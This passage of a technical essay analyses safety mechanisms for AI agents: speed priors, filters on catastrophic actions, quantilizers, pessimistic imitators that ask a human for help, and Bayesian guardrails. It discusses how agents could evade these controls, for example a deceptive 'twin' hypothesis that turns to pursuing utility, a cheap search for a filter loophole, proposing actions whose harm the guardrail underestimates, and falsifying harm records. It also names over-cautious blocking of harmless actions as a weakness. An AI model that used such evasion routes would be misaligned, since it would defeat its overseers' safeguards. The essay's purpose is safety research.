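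The speed priors have the advantage that a designer can calculate an upper limit on $\gamma(C)$. Schmidhuber's prior comes from an algorithm that, in phase $i$, runs every program $p$ of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. According to Filan and colleagues, whatever remains to be counted after $k$ phases adds at most $2^{-k}$ to an action's weight, and the same argument covers any set of fixed-length actions. Programs that never halt made an upper limit on $m(C)$ hard to get, but here their possible contribution shrinks with every phase.

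The first 37 phases take about 10 trillion steps and leave less than $10^{-11}$ uncounted. If the actions the agent can use have only $2^{-30}$ of the total weight, rescaling multiplies the uncounted part by $2^{30}$, and the designer needs 67 phases, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$ steps, for the same bound. The designer also has to test whether each action found is catastrophic.

Calculating an arbitrary string's weight to within, say, 1% is much slower. Filan and colleagues give a method that takes exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for $S_{Kt}$, and they prove that no polynomial-time method exists for either. If one existed, a fast program could always output whichever bit is less likely under the prior. The prior would then be wrong at every step, which contradicts the loss bounds, because they allow only logarithmically many errors on a sequence that a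 fast program produces.

The charge also makes some unbounded costs manageable. Suppose an action's cost never exceeds the number of steps needed to print it, as is the case if the cost equals the action's length. On a prefix-free machine,

$$\sum_x c(x)\,S_{Kt}(x) \;\le\; \sum_p 2^{-|p|} \;\le\; 1$$

so the expected cost is finite, while under $m$ it was infinite. A cost that grows faster still causes the old problem. If $n$ zeros cost $4^n$, the weight of that action shrinks only about as fast as $1/n^3$, and the expected cost is infinite again.

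Penalizing computation time only modestly worsens an imitator's predictions. Filan and colleagues show that if a fast program can estimate the process that generates the data, the extra loss from predicting with $S_{Kt}$ over $n$ steps is at most $2D + 2\sqrt{LD}$, where $L$ is the loss of a predictor that knows the process and $D$ grows like $\log n$. For Schmidhuber's prior, they could prove a similar result only for deterministic processes, and people are not deterministic. The time penalty puts a hypothesis that needs a trillion steps to predict a person about 30 bits behind a shallow rule that needs a thousand, but an accurate hypothesis can make up the difference with fairly little data.

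### Removing recognized catastrophes

A filter deletes recognized catastrophic actions from the base, whereas the rigged machine only made them rarer. Let $R$ be the set of actions it removes. After rescaling, the catastrophic weight is

$$\gamma'(C) = \frac{\gamma(C \setminus R)}{1 - \gamma(R)}$$

If $\gamma(C)$ is one in a million and the filter catches 99.9% of the catastrophic weight, about one in a billion is left, and a 0.01-quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most once in 10 million choices. The filter lowers the risk a thousandfold, or by about 10 bits. A maximizer with the same filter gets no such benefit, because it picks the best action that gets past the filter.

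The designer has to filter before quantilizing. Suppose catastrophic actions make up 1% of the base and rank highest, $q$ is 0.01, and the filter again catches 99.9% of them. Filtering the base first leaves a risk of about 0.1%. If the agent quantilizes first, its top fraction consists entirely of catastrophic actions, and it redraws until the filter misses one, so a catastrophe is certain.

Under a universal base, whatever a filter misses may itself be easy to describe. A program can list the members of $C$, run the filter on each, and print the first that passes. As long as the filter misses at least one,

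$$m(C \setminus R) \ge 2^{-(K(C)+K(R)+c)}$$

where $K(R)$ is the length of the shortest program that runs the filter. A filter that takes 30 bits to describe can therefore lower this minimum by only about 30 bits. A filter made from a large trained network might take billions of bits, and then the bound is too weak to matter. But if the agent's context contains the filter's code, a program can point to it with about 40 bits, and searching for a loophole becomes cheap again.

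When the actions are programs, a perfect filter is impossible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks nothing else. It proves that no algorithm is both sound and complete for any non-trivial dangerous set of the kind it studies. It also proves that no finite blacklist is sound, because such a set is infinite. A designer doesn't need a perfect filter, and one that blocks every program is trivially sound, but it also removes the useful programs. In the earlier risk formula, a strict filter raises both $k$ and $s$, and it makes the agent safer only to the extent that it raises $k$ by more than $s$.

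### An imitator that underestimates people

The filter works only if someone can recognize the catastrophe. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) avoid this requirement in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* by changing how an imitator combines its hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the probabilities its hypotheses assign to an action, so any hypothesis with some weight can make a catastrophic action more likely. Their pessimistic imitator uses the lowest of those probabilities, so including another hypothesis can never raise an action's probability.

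The imitator first ranks its hypotheses $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ by their current weights, from highest to lowest. It takes a hypothesis seriously if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of all those ranked at or above it:

$$w(\nu_n \mid h) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{i \le n} w(\nu_i \mid h)$$

These hypotheses form the top set. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

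$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{top set}} \nu(a \mid h)$$

The minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

Here is an invented example for the trading program, with $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Hypothesis | Weight | In the top set? | Careful trade | Index fund | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
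| Second | 0.30 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 0.09 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bayesian average | | | 0.606 | 0.357 | 0.037 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The Bayesian average gives the crash a probability of 3.7%, but the pessimistic imitator gives it a probability of zero. The imitator asks for help 30% of the time because its leading hypotheses assign different probabilities to the other two actions.

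If the top set contains the hypothesis $\tau$ that describes the person correctly, then $\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) \le \tau(a \mid h)$ for every action, since a minimum can't exceed any of its members. Cohen and colleagues prove that $\tau$ stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w(\tau)$, where $w(\tau)$ is its prior weight. The reason is that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. When $\tau$ generates the data, one divided by its current weight never rises on average, so the chance that this weight ever falls below $\delta$ times the prior weight is at most $\delta$. If

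$$\alpha < \delta\, w(\tau)$$

then with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the weight of $\tau$ stays above $\alpha$, which is enough to keep it in the top set.

Suppose the correct hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe and so has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$. For 99.9% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below about $2^{-110}$. A long initial period of demonstrations allows a larger $\alpha$, because the designer can treat the weights at the end of that period as the new prior. If the correct hypothesis has a weight of one half by then, an $\alpha$ just below 1/2,000 is enough.

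The minimum also reduces the risk from the twins in Theorem 1, which imitate a careful person until something new happens and then pursue utility by any means. A twin that needs many extra bits has too little weight to enter the top set. A twin with a shorter description may enter, but when the new event happens, it disagrees with the honest hypotheses, so the imitator asks for help. The person's answer then lowers the twin's weight.

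### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked would be safe and useless. Cohen and colleagues show that the requests become rare. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\tau)} + 12\right)$$

The imitator may still make infinitely many requests. For example, a request probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ satisfies a bound of this kind. After a million steps, the imitator would ask about once every thousand steps, but it would never stop asking.

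The limit is finite but very large. With two actions, $w(\tau) = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 1/2{,}000$, the limit is about a trillion, which allows nearly $10^{15}$ steps that each have more than a 10% chance of a request. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on $\alpha$ is disappointing and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

Their toy example went far better than the theory guarantees. An imitator replaces a travel adviser who chooses four restaurant features for each of three clients, and a client quits if the choices clearly don't match the desired pattern. The imitator started with $3^{12}$ (531,441) hypotheses and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the adviser about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. But the example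 is very favourable, because the hypotheses include the correct one and a few observations are enough to tell them apart.

Asking also affects the guarantee about long chains of events. When the imitator asks, the person may choose the same action $a$ that the imitator could have chosen, so the total probability of $a$ can reach $(1+\theta)\,\tau(a)$. These factors multiply over many steps. Cohen and colleagues bound the result, but with the numbers above and 1,000 steps, their bound is below 1 only for events whose probability is less than about $10^{-428{,}000}$ when the person acts alone. The bound is zero for an event that the person would never cause.

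### What the quantilizer inherits

To use the pessimistic imitator as a base, the designer adds "ask for help" to the list of actions and gives it the missing probability. The weights then add up to 1, and the quantilizer's inequality gives

$$Q(a) \;\le\; \frac{\nu_\alpha(a)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{\tau(a)}{q}$$

for every other action. Adding up over $C$ shows that the agent itself causes a catastrophe at most $1/q$ times as often as the person would. The person might cause one when asked, so the total risk is at most $(1/q + 1)\,\tau(C)$. If the person would never do it, the risk is zero for every $q$. All this depends on the correct hypothesis being in the top set. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* proves the corresponding result for agents with a KL limit. Any policy within $b$ bits of $\nu_\alpha$ is also within $b$ bits of the person.

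Rescaling the other actions' weights to add up to 1, with no option to ask, would weaken this guarantee or destroy it. In the table, it raises the index fund from 0.3 to about 0.43, above the 0.3 that the person would give it if the first hypothesis is correct. In general, if the missing probability is $r$, the bound becomes

$$Q(C) \;\le\; \frac{\tau(C)}{(1-r)\,q}$$

If the person causes a catastrophe once in a billion choices, a 0.01-quantilizer that can ask causes one at most once in 10 million. If the leading hypotheses disagree so much that only one ten-millionth of the probability remains, rescaling raises this bound to 1, which guarantees nothing. A catastrophe with probability exactly zero under $\tau$ stays at zero after rescaling, but few human actions have probability exactly zero, and rescaling is impossible if every action's minimum is zero.

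The agent may have to ask for help often. If the actions other than asking have a combined weight of 0.001 and all rank above asking, a 0.01-quantilizer acts 10% of the time and asks the other 90%. The agent asks even more often when plans are long. An imitator that asks with 1% probability at each step finishes a 1,000-step plan without help about once in 23,000 attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer that draws whole plans, and treats any interrupted plan as a request for help, would then complete at most about 0.4% of them.

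The theorem also requires that the imitator's hypotheses include the correct one about the person, and that the designer have some idea of its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance on estimating that weight. Some requirement of this kind may be unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an algorithm either asks its mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense, their algorithm's rate of asking and its shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero.

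No practical version of the pessimistic imitator exists. Restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time makes it computable in principle, but nobody knows how to approximate the top set for anything like a language model. A designer could train several models and take the minimum of their predictions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes this as a possible step in the right direction, but expresses reluctance to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. Models trained on the same data could easily share a mistake, and then their minimum would contain it.

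### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the top set to theories about the world. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and a guardrail rejects the action if any theory in the top set gives a probability of harm above a chosen threshold. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the highest of these predictions is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time.

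If a quantilizer draws only from actions that pass this test, the probability that its action causes harm is at most the threshold. This bound doesn't depend on $\gamma(C)$ or $1/q$, and it would hold even for a maximizer choosing from the same actions. However, the threshold applies to each action separately. With a 10% threshold, an agent that takes 25 actions could cause harm with a probability of about 93%, if each action carries an independent 10% risk.

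The guarantee requires a prior that gives the true theory some weight, a definition of harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and enough computation to find the most pessimistic theory in the top set for each proposed action. If the designer uses an approximation, the agent may learn to propose actions whose harm the approximation underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this among the open problems.

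The guardrail's main weakness is excessive caution. Under a universal prior, a twin of the true theory might predict harm whenever some simple, new event happens. If the true theory has nearly all the weight and $\alpha$ is $2^{-37}$, every such twin that takes fewer than about 37 extra bits to describe is in the top set, and the guardrail rejects any action that would trigger its event. The pessimistic imitator could resolve such a disagreement by asking a person, but an agent that never takes the action doesn't learn that it was harmless. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour here as well.

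One test of the guardrail used a game with ten options, each of which gives a random reward when chosen. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent had to work out which of 1,024 theories about the average rewards was correct. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. This is weak evidence for the method's practical value, although averaging was easier in this game because there were so few theories and none were misleading.

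The guardrail can also block some attempts to tamper with its evidence. One theory may predict when harm happens, and another when the records show harm. Their predictions are the same until someone falsifies a record, so with a small enough $\alpha$ both theories stay in the top set until then. If falsifying records is a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the second theory, and the protection could disappear.

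A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), describes a guardrail that blocks an output if it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more compared with withholding it. If that amount corresponds to a factor of ten and withholding an output carries odds of harm of one in a million, the guardrail blocks outputs with odds of one in 100,000 or worse. The system must also keep the total increase over a whole run below a limit, because small risks can add up even when each action stays below its own threshold.

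Like the imitator that asks for help, this guardrail needs a safe fallback. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* notes that cases where abstaining is risky require a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action. For the cooling-valve controller, doing nothing all day was the catastrophe, so its designer would have to make "open the valve" the default.
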